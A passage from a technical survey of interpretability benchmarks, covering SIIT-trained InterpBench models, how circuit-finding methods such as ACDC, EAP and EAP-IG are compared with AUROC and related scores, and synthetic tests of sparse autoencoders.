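where the sum runs over pairs of a base input b and a source input s, and IntInv is a model's output after the interchange intervention. The network does well if the same swap has the same effect on it as on the algorithm.

Suppose a network should add three numbers by first adding a and b and then adding c. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of a + b with the source value gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 when the component aligned with a + b gets its activation from the source input. If that component has learned to add b and c instead, the output will be 1 + 12 = 13. Without the swap, both networks would output 6, and ordinary training would not reveal the difference.

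The loss compares only outputs, so the component may store the 9 in any form that later components can use. The re-encoding that spoiled the compressed sorting model would therefore not be a problem here. But this freedom also makes the ground truth less detailed, because it specifies which component carries the target position but not whether the position is stored as a one-hot code or a number.

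IIT has a gap, however, because it intervenes only on components that the researcher has aligned with a variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one node. They describe the failure in general terms, and the following numbers are one way it could happen. Node A should compute 3x, and the output unit adds up all three nodes and then adds 2. Instead, A learns to pass on x, and the later nodes B and C each copy A's output.

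| Run | A | B | C | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4, no swap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| x = 4, with A's value from x = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| x = 4, with B's value from x = 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 14 |

IIT checks only the first two rows, and the network passes both. But A contributes only a third of the result, so the statement "A computes 3x, and B and C are not involved" is false.

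Gupta and colleagues close the gap with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which adds a strictness loss:

Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(M_L, b, s, U) ).

U is a component with no aligned variable, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. A swap at U should leave the output at y_b. In the example, the swap at B gives 20 instead of 14, and the resulting penalty pushes the computation into A. The training also includes a behaviour loss, which compares the network's output with the correct one without an intervention. This loss keeps the network from fitting the interventions while getting worse at the task.

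The weights on these losses need to be chosen carefully. In trials on four tasks, too little weight on the strictness loss let components outside the circuit influence the output, while too much made the network match the algorithm's variables less well. The best weight varied between tasks, and sensitivity to the random seed ranged from very low to high.

SIIT also has a loophole that lets a component outside the circuit write a constant, because it penalises components only when changing their activations makes a difference. Suppose A writes 3x, B always writes 2, and the output unit adds them. Interchange interventions can't detect B's contribution, because its activation is the same on every input. Gupta and colleagues point out that such activations are constant only on inputs like those in the task, so B might do something else on unfamiliar ones.

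### The 86 models of InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used this procedure to build InterpBench, a collection of test models. Nearly all of the models started as RASP programs, of which GPT-4 wrote 26 from a few examples and the other 59 came from TracrBench. Tracr compiled each program into a transformer, which served as the high-level model for training a new one. The paper's experiments use 16 of these 85 models, and Gupta and colleagues added the other 69 later.

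The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while those compiled by Tracr usually have one or two, so some of the new heads are not part of the circuit. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each compiled MLP block corresponds to the MLP block in the same layer. The new heads have half the internal dimension of Tracr's. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads in a layer combined, and the MLP block is four times as wide as the stream. Training used between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs per task and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

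Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they scored 100 per cent on two measures. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps at aligned components after which the network and the algorithm agree. The second, strict interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps at other components that leave the output unchanged. Many of the later models scored slightly below 100 per cent. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.92 per cent on the first measure and 99.62 per cent on the second.

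One model has a handwritten circuit instead of a RASP program. Its task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model continues a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the name that appeared only once. The circuit is a simplified version of one that Wang and colleagues found by hand in the language model GPT-2 small. One step detects that a name has occurred twice, the next passes this information along, and the last raises the logits of all names except the repeated one. The network has six layers with four heads each, and every step corresponds to a whole layer, so the ground truth is coarser than in the other models.

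Sources differ on how many models of each kind there are, though the total is 86 either way. Gupta and colleagues count 85 compiled programs and one IOI model. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 models derived from RASP and left out two IOI tasks. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, also count 84 compiled programs and two IOI models, the second being a next-token version of the first. The counts may differ because Gupta and colleagues list a program for removing consecutive duplicates twice, once among the 16 main models and once among the later 69.

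To test whether the strictness loss was necessary, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of models with IIT alone, setting the weight of the strictness loss to zero and keeping the rest of the training the same. They swapped one component at a time and recorded how often the output changed. In the IIT models, components outside the circuit often had large effects. In the SIIT models, most outside components had no effect, and the most influential one, in the `frac_prevs` model, changed 9 per cent of outputs. Most components inside the circuits had large effects, but the model that copies its input unchanged had a circuit component whose effect rounded to zero.

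Researchers previously had to work with circuits like the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In the same measurement on that model, swapping a component inside the circuit changed 2.8 per cent of outputs on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for a component outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. These averages exclude the first MLP block, which the published circuit does not classify as inside or outside. Swapping that block changed 99.9 per cent of outputs.

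### Are the models realistic?

Gupta and colleagues compared SIIT models with networks trained naturally on the same tasks. They first compared the distributions of weights in one matrix of the `frac_prevs` model, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

They then compared how the models respond to ACDC, a circuit-finding method that works backwards from a network's output and removes each connection whose effect on the result is below a threshold. At each of several thresholds, they set the components that ACDC had rejected to their average activations and measured the accuracy of what remained. If two models lose accuracy at similar thresholds, they behave similarly under ACDC.

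| Compared with a naturally trained network | Tracr | IIT | SIIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between weight distributions (one task) | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of accuracy across thresholds (average of five tasks) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On both tests, the SIIT models are much closer to natural ones than the Tracr models are. Their circuits were also harder to recover with ACDC than those in Tracr models. The IIT models are closer still to natural ones, as one might expect if each added constraint makes a model a little less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between IIT and SIIT too small to support a substantial claim.

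This is a limited kind of realism. A histogram of weights would look the same after shuffling the matrix, so it can show that the weights have ordinary sizes but not that they have an ordinary arrangement. To keep the comparison fair in both tests, Gupta and colleagues trained SIIT networks with the same architecture as the Tracr originals, without the spare heads of the published SIIT networks. "Natural" here also means a tiny network that has learned one small algorithm, which is far smaller and simpler than a language model.

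The models also share two of Tracr's limitations. Those derived from Tracr have no layer normalisation, as Tan and colleagues note. Gupta and colleagues think the models also have too few features to show superposition, which the compression experiment had tried to introduce, because each model performs a single task. The circuits are small as well. Khan and colleagues count 163 components in the 84 circuits, an average of 1.94 each, and the largest circuit has ten. Many programs apply one function, such as squaring, to every number separately, which a single MLP block can do.

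### When zeros give a different answer

The SIIT models were trained to withstand interchange interventions, so passing a test that uses them is weaker evidence than passing another kind of test. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with two other types of ablation. They reached the same conclusion when they replaced a single component's activation with its average, but not when they replaced it with zeros.

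In eight of the 16 main models, zeroing any one component outside the circuit had no effect on the output. In the other eight, at least one outside component affected the output when zeroed. The worst case was a program that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. Zeroing the median outside component changed 75 per cent of its outputs, and zeroing one particular component changed all of them. In a model that detects spam keywords, zeroing the circuit's components changed nothing, while zeroing a component outside the circuit changed up to 10 per cent of outputs.

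Gupta and colleagues write that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". It may also reflect the unreliability of zero ablation. The loophole in the strictness loss suggests a third possibility, compatible with both, that a component outside the circuit supplies a constant that later components need. Swapping that component's activations between inputs would not reveal the constant, and replacing them with their average would leave it in place. Only setting them to zero would remove it. Consistent with this, most of the outside components with large zero-ablation effects had small activations that hardly varied. A few did not fit this explanation, including the last MLP block of a model that counts words by length, whose role Gupta and colleagues say is not well understood.

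The published labels are therefore best read as a list of components that carry information that varies between inputs. A method that ablates with zeros will also pick up components that supply constants, and it could score lower for including them even though the model uses them.

Ablating everything outside the circuit at once is a harder test, and it corresponds to the usual measure of faithfulness. With all the outside components set to their averages, the accuracy of the 16 models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of about 86. The model that scored 0 was `frac_prevs`, whose answers counted as wrong if they were off by 0.05 or more. Even with a tolerance of 0.1, which is loose for correct answers that all lie between 0 and 1, only 28.9 per cent of its answers were right. By this measure, the model's true circuit is not faithful, so a method that searches for the most faithful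 subset of components may well return a different one.

Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many activations at once easily produces combinations the network has never seen, and that realistic models should have the same problem. Another possible explanation is that the strictness loss for the 16 main models swapped only one outside component at a time, so their training did not prepare them for losing all of these components together.

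Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) raise a related concern in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. Two heads outside the circuit could both carry a copy of some useful result, and a later MLP block could ignore whichever copy disagrees with the rest. Swapping either head alone would then change nothing, even though the network relies on the pair. They therefore include each component outside the circuit in the swap with 50 per cent probability, so that both heads are sometimes swapped at once. Gupta and colleagues used this method for the 69 later models, but their ablation results cover only the first 16.

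Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reviewed the tasks in the original release. They concluded that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation, and named five models as the most robust: `frac_prevs`, the bracket program, and programs that classify tokens by frequency, remove consecutive duplicates and extract unique tokens. All five are among the eight models in which zeroing a component outside the circuit had an effect. The other eight, in which it had no effect, mostly perform tasks that treat each token separately, such as checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. With only 16 models this could be a coincidence, but the evidence that a circuit is complete seems to be clearest for the tasks with the least structure to find.

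### Several circuits in one model

A language model uses the same components for many tasks, whereas an InterpBench model has one task and one circuit. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to build a transformer in which several known circuits run through the same MLP blocks. They hoped that its neurons would become polysemantic, with each responding to several unrelated things. Such a model could test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Gupta and colleagues had not evaluated SAEs because the InterpBench models contain so few features.

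They started with four tasks. Two check brackets, one for whether a string is balanced so far and the other for whether it contains more opening than closing brackets. The other two remove repeated letters, one only when the repeats are consecutive and the other wherever they occur. For each task, they designed an algorithm by hand, assigned each step to one attention head or MLP block, and trained a transformer on that task alone to check that it could learn the circuit. Then they combined the algorithms into a single high-level model and trained one transformer to match it. The circuits share MLP blocks but not heads. An extra token at the start of each input identifies the task, and a head outside all four circuits is assigned to read it.

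Interchange interventions are awkward in such a model when the two inputs come from different tasks. Suppose the base input is a string of letters and the source input is a string of brackets. If the swap affects the component that reads the task label, the high-level model has to apply the bracket algorithm to letters, which that algorithm is not defined for. Restricting swaps to inputs from the same task would avoid this, but then no intervention would test the component that reads the label. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead replaced each meaningless token with a random one from the right vocabulary.

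The original SIIT procedure updates the weights three times for each batch of data, once for each loss. Gupta and colleagues had found that a single update on the sum of the losses worked less well. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, because it averages over many past steps. When they made it average over fewer steps, a single update was enough. The later InterpBench models also use this change.

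The trained transformers are public under the name *polysemantic benchmarks*, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time before they could train SAEs on them or check whether their neurons were polysemantic. Tasks that share an MLP block could still use separate neurons if the block has enough of them. Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered forcing the circuits to share particular neurons but decided against it, because they wanted the overlap to arise from training, as it does in ordinary networks.

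They also foresaw that such a test could be hard to interpret. If an SAE fails to find the features that the designers expect, the SAE may be at fault, or it may be right and training may have produced a different mechanism from the intended one. Distinguishing the two would require evidence about the features that does not come from the SAE. SIIT does not supply that evidence, because it fixes which component carries a variable but not how the component represents it. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying SIIT to subspaces of the activations instead of whole heads, which would make the ground truth more specific. They also list models with many circuits as future work. The benchmarks that Khan and colleagues and Tan and colleagues built on InterpBench in 2026 still use single-task models.

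## How well do circuit-finding methods recover known circuits?

Each InterpBench model comes with a list of the true connections in its circuit, so researchers can use the collection to score methods that search for circuits automatically. These methods treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the embeddings, attention heads, MLP blocks and output. A connection runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output. Because all later layers read from the residual stream, even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections.

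Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can patch a single connection. To patch the connection from head A to head B, the researcher subtracts A's contribution from the stream that B reads and adds the contribution that A makes on another input. All other components still read A's original contribution. The methods below therefore pair a clean input, on which the model performs the task, with a corrupted input, in which the relevant information is different or missing. A connection that stays in the circuit keeps its clean value, and one that a method removes gets its corrupted value.

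### Four ways to search for a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that researchers commonly followed when finding circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the network, and then patched repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour did not depend on. The paper's method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching and tests connections one at a time.

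1. It runs the model on the corrupted inputs and stores the activations.
2. It starts with the full graph and looks at the connections into the output node.
3. It gives one of these connections its corrupted value and measures how much further the predictions move from those of the full model, usually as a KL divergence.
4. If the increase is smaller than a threshold τ, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it restores the clean value.
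5. After trying every connection into a node, it moves back to the node before, until it reaches the input.

If G is the full model and H is the circuit at that stage, ACDC removes a connection e when

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ.

Each decision depends on the earlier ones, so the order matters. The four-unit XOR network has two redundant pairs of units, A and B, and C and D. Suppose ACDC is run on this network, scoring only its yes-or-no answers and using 0, 0 as the corrupted input. If it tries D and C first, it removes both, because A and B still give every answer correctly, and it then has to keep A and B. If it tries A and B first, it ends up with C and D, so it finds half of the mechanism either way. Conmy and colleagues report that the order changed the result in one of their experiments.

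Subnetwork probing (SP) considers all parts of the network together. It gives each component a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replaces the component's activation with

m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation.

Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, with a penalty on the number of components that remain. A coefficient λ weights the penalty, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, SP rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Cao, Sanh and Rush designed the method in 2021 to find parts of a network from which a simple classifier could still read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, trained the masks on KL divergence and used corrupted activations where the original used zeros.

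The basic version of SP returns components, so to score it on connections, Gupta and colleagues count a connection as part of the circuit if SP keeps the components at both ends. This can count too many connections, since a chain of six components has only five true connections but may have up to 15 possible ones. A second version of SP avoids this problem by learning a mask for every connection.

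Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of patching runs with an estimate. Let m be the vector that a connection passes to the receiving component, and L the measure of the model's performance. The effect of patching the connection is approximately

L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (m_corrupted − m_clean) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the receiving component's input on the clean run. The gradient gives the rate at which L would respond to a small change in that input. If a connection passes on the number 2 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is −0.1, EAP estimates that patching it would change L by 3 × −0.1 = −0.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model provide all the numbers needed for every connection. EAP then ranks the connections by the size of their estimated effects.

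The approximation treats L as a straight line, so it can fail where L is flat. Suppose L equals a when a is below 1 and stays at 1 when a is 1 or more. If a connection changes a from 3 in the clean run to 0 in the corrupted run, L falls from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so EAP estimates the connection's effect as −3 × 0 = 0 and ranks it at the bottom.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses this by taking the gradient at K points between the corrupted and clean runs and averaging:

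(m_corrupted − m_clean) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇Lₖ.

In the example, the gradient is 1 where a is below 1, which is a third of the path, and 0 on the rest. The average gradient is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by −3 gives −1, the true effect. The amount of computation grows with K, which was 10 in the InterpBench experiments.

### Scoring a ranked list

The size of the circuit that each of these methods returns depends on the threshold, penalty or number of top-ranked connections the researcher chooses. Precision and recall describe only one circuit at a time, so researchers often compare methods across the whole range of sizes using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of true connections that the circuit includes (the recall) against the share of untrue connections that it includes. The area under it equals the probability that the method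 ranks a random true connection above a random untrue one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A method can have a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit, because nearly all connections are outside the true circuit and most of those are easy to rule out. Suppose 15 of a model's 262 connections are in the true circuit, and a method ranks them 16th to 30th. The method's top 15 connections are then all wrong, but each true connection still ranks above 232 of the 247 connections outside the circuit, so the AUROC is 232/247, or about 0.94.

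| Circuit accepted | True connections in it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All 262 | 15 | 0.06 | 1 |

If a researcher accepted as many top-ranked connections as the true circuit has, all of them would be wrong. Average precision is more sensitive to such errors. It is the mean of the precision at the rank of each true connection (1/16 at the first, 2/17 at the second, and so on up to 15/30). Here it is 0.32, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

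AUROC and average precision both need the true connections. Two scores that Tan and colleagues took from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) need only the model's behaviour. Both start from faithfulness, rescaled so that it is 0 when every connection has its corrupted value and 1 for the full model. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of all connections, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD) are

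CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

Good circuits have a high CPR and a low CMD. The two metrics can conflict when a circuit performs better than the full model, for example because it leaves out a component that hurts performance on the task. A faithfulness of 1.2 would raise the CPR but count as a deviation of 0.2 in the CMD.

The integral also gives most of the weight to large circuits, since half of its range lies between 50 and 100 per cent of the connections. A method whose circuits failed completely below 10 per cent of the connections and worked perfectly at every larger size would still have a CPR of 0.9.

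### ACDC on compiled models in 2023

Conmy and colleagues used five circuits to test ACDC, SP and an older method that ranks components by importance. Researchers had found three of the circuits by hand in trained language models. The other two were the whole mechanisms of Tracr models, one running `frac_prevs` and one reversing a list.

One of the hand-found circuits in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had identified. ACDC had a higher AUROC than both rivals on this task, on indirect object identification and on the list-reversing Tracr model. But the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted inputs and on the performance measure, and Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC is not robust.

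ACDC's results on the two Tracr models depended heavily on the replacement activations. When Conmy and colleagues took these from corrupted inputs, ACDC did poorly on both models, though it beat its rivals on one. It recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when they patched with zeros instead.

The way Tracr builds its models probably explains the difference. The `frac_prevs` model uses each token's position to select the tokens before it, but positions are the same in any two inputs of equal length. Patching in position information from another input therefore changes nothing, and ACDC discards a connection that the model needs. Replacing the position information with zeros does remove it. Zeros are also harmless everywhere else in a Tracr model, because its idle blocks already output exactly zero. This advantage doesn't extend to SIIT models, where setting components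 outside the labelled circuit to zero can have large effects.

These tests included only two models of known structure, both built by the same compiler, so they provided little evidence about which method was better. Across the five circuits, SP appeared about as good as ACDC.

### The InterpBench comparison in 2024

Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, both versions of SP, EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main InterpBench models and compared the methods' AUROC scores. The methods treat an attention head's query, key and value inputs separately, but SIIT had only fixed what whole heads do, so a trained head could do its job mainly through where it attends or mainly through what it copies. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a head as found if a method returned any of its three inputs, and they treated the ground truth in the same way.

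| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that a random ACDC score is the higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| SP on connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC was clearly better than the component version of SP, which the 2023 tests could not establish. There was no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, and EAP was much worse. The difference between ACDC and the connection version of SP is less convincing. It is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but it is one of ten comparisons among the five methods, and a chance of 0.54 is close to even.

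That row also looks odd next to the EAP-IG row, which has a larger effect but a weaker p-value. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 models, that test would give a p-value of roughly 0.7 for an effect of 0.54 and about 0.02 for an effect of 0.74. The published p-values fit better with a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. If Gupta and colleagues used a paired test, ACDC was ahead of the connection version of SP fairly consistently but by small margins. A paired test would make sense here because some circuits are harder for every method.

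Gupta and colleagues inspected the SIIT models and found that their gradients were very small. They suggest that this explains the weakness of both EAP and SP, which rely on gradients, and that the gradients were small because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. ACDC needs no gradients because it measures the effects of interventions directly.

Small gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because if every gradient shrank by the same factor, EAP's scores would shrink with it and their ranking would stay the same. The ranking gets worse if some gradients vanish while the true effects remain large, as in the example where L was flat at the clean value. Fully trained classifiers plausibly have this problem, because Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy as the measure for EAP on classification tasks, and cross-entropy is close to its minimum, and so nearly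 flat, when a model is almost certain of the right answer. EAP-IG's good performance fits this explanation, because EAP-IG also computes gradients at points away from the clean run. But nobody has tested the explanation, for instance by stopping SIIT earlier and running EAP again.

ACDC was not the best method on every model. Every other method except EAP beat it on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. Gupta and colleagues left the explanation for later work.

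### Learning from circuits that are already known

ACDC, SP, EAP and EAP-IG start from scratch on each model. Tan and colleagues asked whether a method could instead learn from examples to recognize true connections, and reran the older methods for comparison.

They had a mathematical reason to think that a score for each connection in isolation would miss something. Let δ₁ be the change in L from patching one connection, δ₂ the change from patching another, and δ₁₂ the change from patching both. The interaction between the two connections is

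I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

Suppose two connections carry the same signal to a component that needs only one copy. Patching either one changes nothing, so δ₁ and δ₂ are 0, but patching both destroys the answer and changes L by −1. The interaction is −1, and neither connection looks important by itself. Tan and colleagues prove that when two connections feed the same input and the changes are small, the interaction is approximately

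I ≈ Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂,

where Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes in what the connections pass on, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the shared input. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it leaves this term out entirely. EAP-IG can pick up some of the curvature, but it divides the result among the scores of individual connections and does not record which pairs interact. The proof assumes that L is smooth, which rules out some common components and measures, though the definition of the interaction still applies to them.

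Tan and colleagues' method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains a graph neural network, in which neighbouring nodes of a graph exchange information. For each connection, the network takes the sending component's output and the receiving component's input, on both the clean and corrupted inputs to the model, and the gradient at both ends. In the version they selected, each connection becomes a node in a new graph, and two nodes are neighbours if information can flow through one connection and then the other. After several rounds of exchange, the network gives each connection a probability of belonging to the circuit. Training compares these probabilities with the true circuits.

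Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. Their version trains a small network to choose a set of connections that preserves the transformer's output. Unlike GCL, it needs no known circuits and trains a new network for every model.

Tan and colleagues added eight models of their own to InterpBench and removed those with matching circuits. They kept related models in the same set, either training or test, so that GCL would not be trained on a near copy of a test model. This left 25 models for training and 16 for testing. They tried 46 configurations of GCL and chose one by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set. They averaged the results on the test models over five random seeds.

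On the 16 test models, GCL had a median AUROC of 0.946 and PGExplainer had 0.950. EAP-IG had the highest median, while ACDC and EAP were slightly below GCL. When Tan and colleagues removed the exchange of information between connections, GCL's median fell to 0.926, so the structure of the graph helped somewhat, but the network performed nearly as well without it. One possible reason is that the same procedure produced the training and test models, so GCL could learn patterns specific to that procedure, such as which blocks tend to be in use. Tan and colleagues do not claim that GCL is the best method, and they limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models.

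### A change of ranking

Those medians come from curves with only ten points, for circuits containing 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the connections. On small models, the smallest of these circuits contain one connection or none, so only a few points give information about the part of the curve where methods differ. For example, the invented ranking with true connections in places 16 to 30 has an AUROC of 0.939, but joining the ten points with straight lines gives about 0.930. That error is larger than the gap between GCL and PGExplainer.

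When Tan and colleagues repeated the calculation with every possible threshold, the order changed. ACDC came first with a median of 0.979, followed by EAP-IG with 0.975 and EAP with 0.960. GCL had a median of 0.945, using a configuration that cross-validation chose separately for this measure, and PGExplainer fell below GCL. The exchange of information mattered more than before, as GCL's median was 0.858 without it.

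The averages over the 16 models, together with the other scores, are as follows.

| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Average precision | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.956 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.945 | 0.054 |
| GCL | 0.914 | 0.489 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.831 | 0.168 |
| PGExplainer | 0.879 | 0.553 | 0.894 | 0.105 |
| SP on connections | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.952 | 0.047 |
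| SP on components | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.861 | 0.138 |

ACDC and EAP-IG are near the top of every column, in line with the 2024 comparison. EAP did better than the 2024 results suggested it would, at least on AUROC. Its average AUROC is well below its median, which suggests that it ranks connections well on most models and badly on a few. The two comparisons used different selections of models, and it is not clear whether that explains the change in EAP's performance.

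The methods score much lower on average precision than on AUROC. In the median test model, about 6 per cent of the connections are true, the same proportion as in the invented example with 262 connections, and the many untrue ones raise the AUROC. Tan and colleagues also looked at circuits with no more connections than the true one. Under this limit, ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG had a median recall between 56 and 59 per cent. ACDC had the highest median precision, 71 per cent, compared with 60 for EAP and 58 for EAP-IG. The best methods therefore miss about two-fifths of a typical circuit in tiny models with one task each.

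Larger circuits include nearly all the correct connections but also many incorrect ones. When circuits contained 10 per cent of all connections, EAP-IG had a median recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 29 per cent, while ACDC had 98 per cent and 34 per cent. That may be good enough for narrowing down where to look, but not for a claim about exactly how the model works.

### True connections and preserved behaviour

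In every row of the table, CPR and CMD add up to 0.999, so on these models the two scores contain the same information. Tan and colleagues calculated both over a range from 0.1 to 100 per cent, and the scores add up to the width of that range if circuits hardly ever perform better than the full model. CPR and CMD rank some methods differently from the scores based on true connections. The connection version of SP is second to last on AUROC but almost level with ACDC on CPR, while GCL is third on AUROC and last on CPR.

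Part of the reason is that AUROC treats all true connections alike, although losing one of them can be enough to break a circuit. For example, a model might have 110 connections and a circuit that is a chain of four, which fails if any link is missing. One method might rank three of the links first, second and third, and the remaining link 40th. Another might rank the four links 10th to 13th.

| | Links at 1, 2, 3 and 40 | Links at 10, 11, 12 and 13 |
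|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average precision | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Connections needed before the circuit works | 40 | 13 |
| Approximate CPR | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The two methods have the same AUROC. Average precision is higher for the method that ranks three true links at the top, while CPR is higher for the one that completes the chain sooner, even though the first nine links it picks are all wrong. Wrong links don't harm the behaviour as long as they carry their clean values.

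The methods' training objectives also support this. SP adjusts its masks to preserve the model's predictions, and its objective doesn't reward including a true connection that the predictions don't need. GCL learns from the labels alone, and its loss penalises all missed connections equally, whether or not the model can work without them.

Redundancy can make recall and CPR differ even for a method that makes no mistakes about behaviour. If two true connections carry the same signal, ACDC will discard one of them, as it discards one of the pairs in the XOR network. This lowers its recall, but CPR gives credit for a circuit that works at a smaller size.

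## How are methods for finding features and weight components tested?

Circuit-finding methods identify components or connections but not the information they carry. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to identify that information by finding the features in a model's activations. InterpBench models are not very useful for testing SAEs. SAEs are designed to handle superposition, and Gupta and colleagues think these single-task models have too few features to show it. The InterpBench labels also do not specify which directions in the activations correspond to features. Researchers therefore often test SAEs on synthetic activations, which they make by adding together directions they have chosen.

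### Activations with known features

The usual recipe for an activation x is

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1. The number bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not, and cᵢ is its strength. Only a few features are active at a time, so most terms are zero. The SAE receives many such activations but not the directions.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns x into a list of numbers z, one for each of the SAE's learned units. Researchers call these units latents, to distinguish them from the true features. The decoder multiplies each number by that latent's learned direction dⱼ and adds up the results, usually with a constant vector b:

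x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + b.

In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. Newer SAEs control the number of active latents in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values of z for each activation, while a BatchTopK SAE selects the largest values across a whole batch, so some activations get more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations using only its first few latents, which encourages it to put common concepts there.

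Ideally, the learned directions dⱼ match the true directions fᵢ. But the training objective doesn't include fᵢ, and incorrect directions can score better on it. Suppose a model has a "dog" feature and a "golden retriever" feature that is active only when "dog" is. A correct SAE needs two active latents for a retriever. An SAE with one latent along "dog" and another along "dog plus retriever" reconstructs the activations just as well with only one active latent for any dog. The sparsity penalty therefore favours this incorrect SAE, whose "dog" latent stays off for retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption.

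### Good reconstructions without the true features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the features. The synthetic data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. That is 32 features per dimension, whereas earlier synthetic tests typically had about two. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data exactly.

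They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one. The closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.35 to a true direction, so a similarity above 0.8 is very unlikely to be luck.

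| SAE type | Features recovered, all equally frequent | Features recovered, frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful types still explained between 67 and 73 per cent of the variance. When the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered nearly all of them from the same kind of data, so the activations must contain enough information to identify them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

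When frequencies varied, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. This variation is closer to what researchers observe in language models. Even TopK missed more than half the features in this setting, and all four types found mainly the common features. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so learning it improves an SAE's training objective only slightly.

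### SynthSAEBench

In Korznikov and colleagues' data, features activate independently of one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds some of the dependencies that concepts have in language. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and generates an activation as follows.

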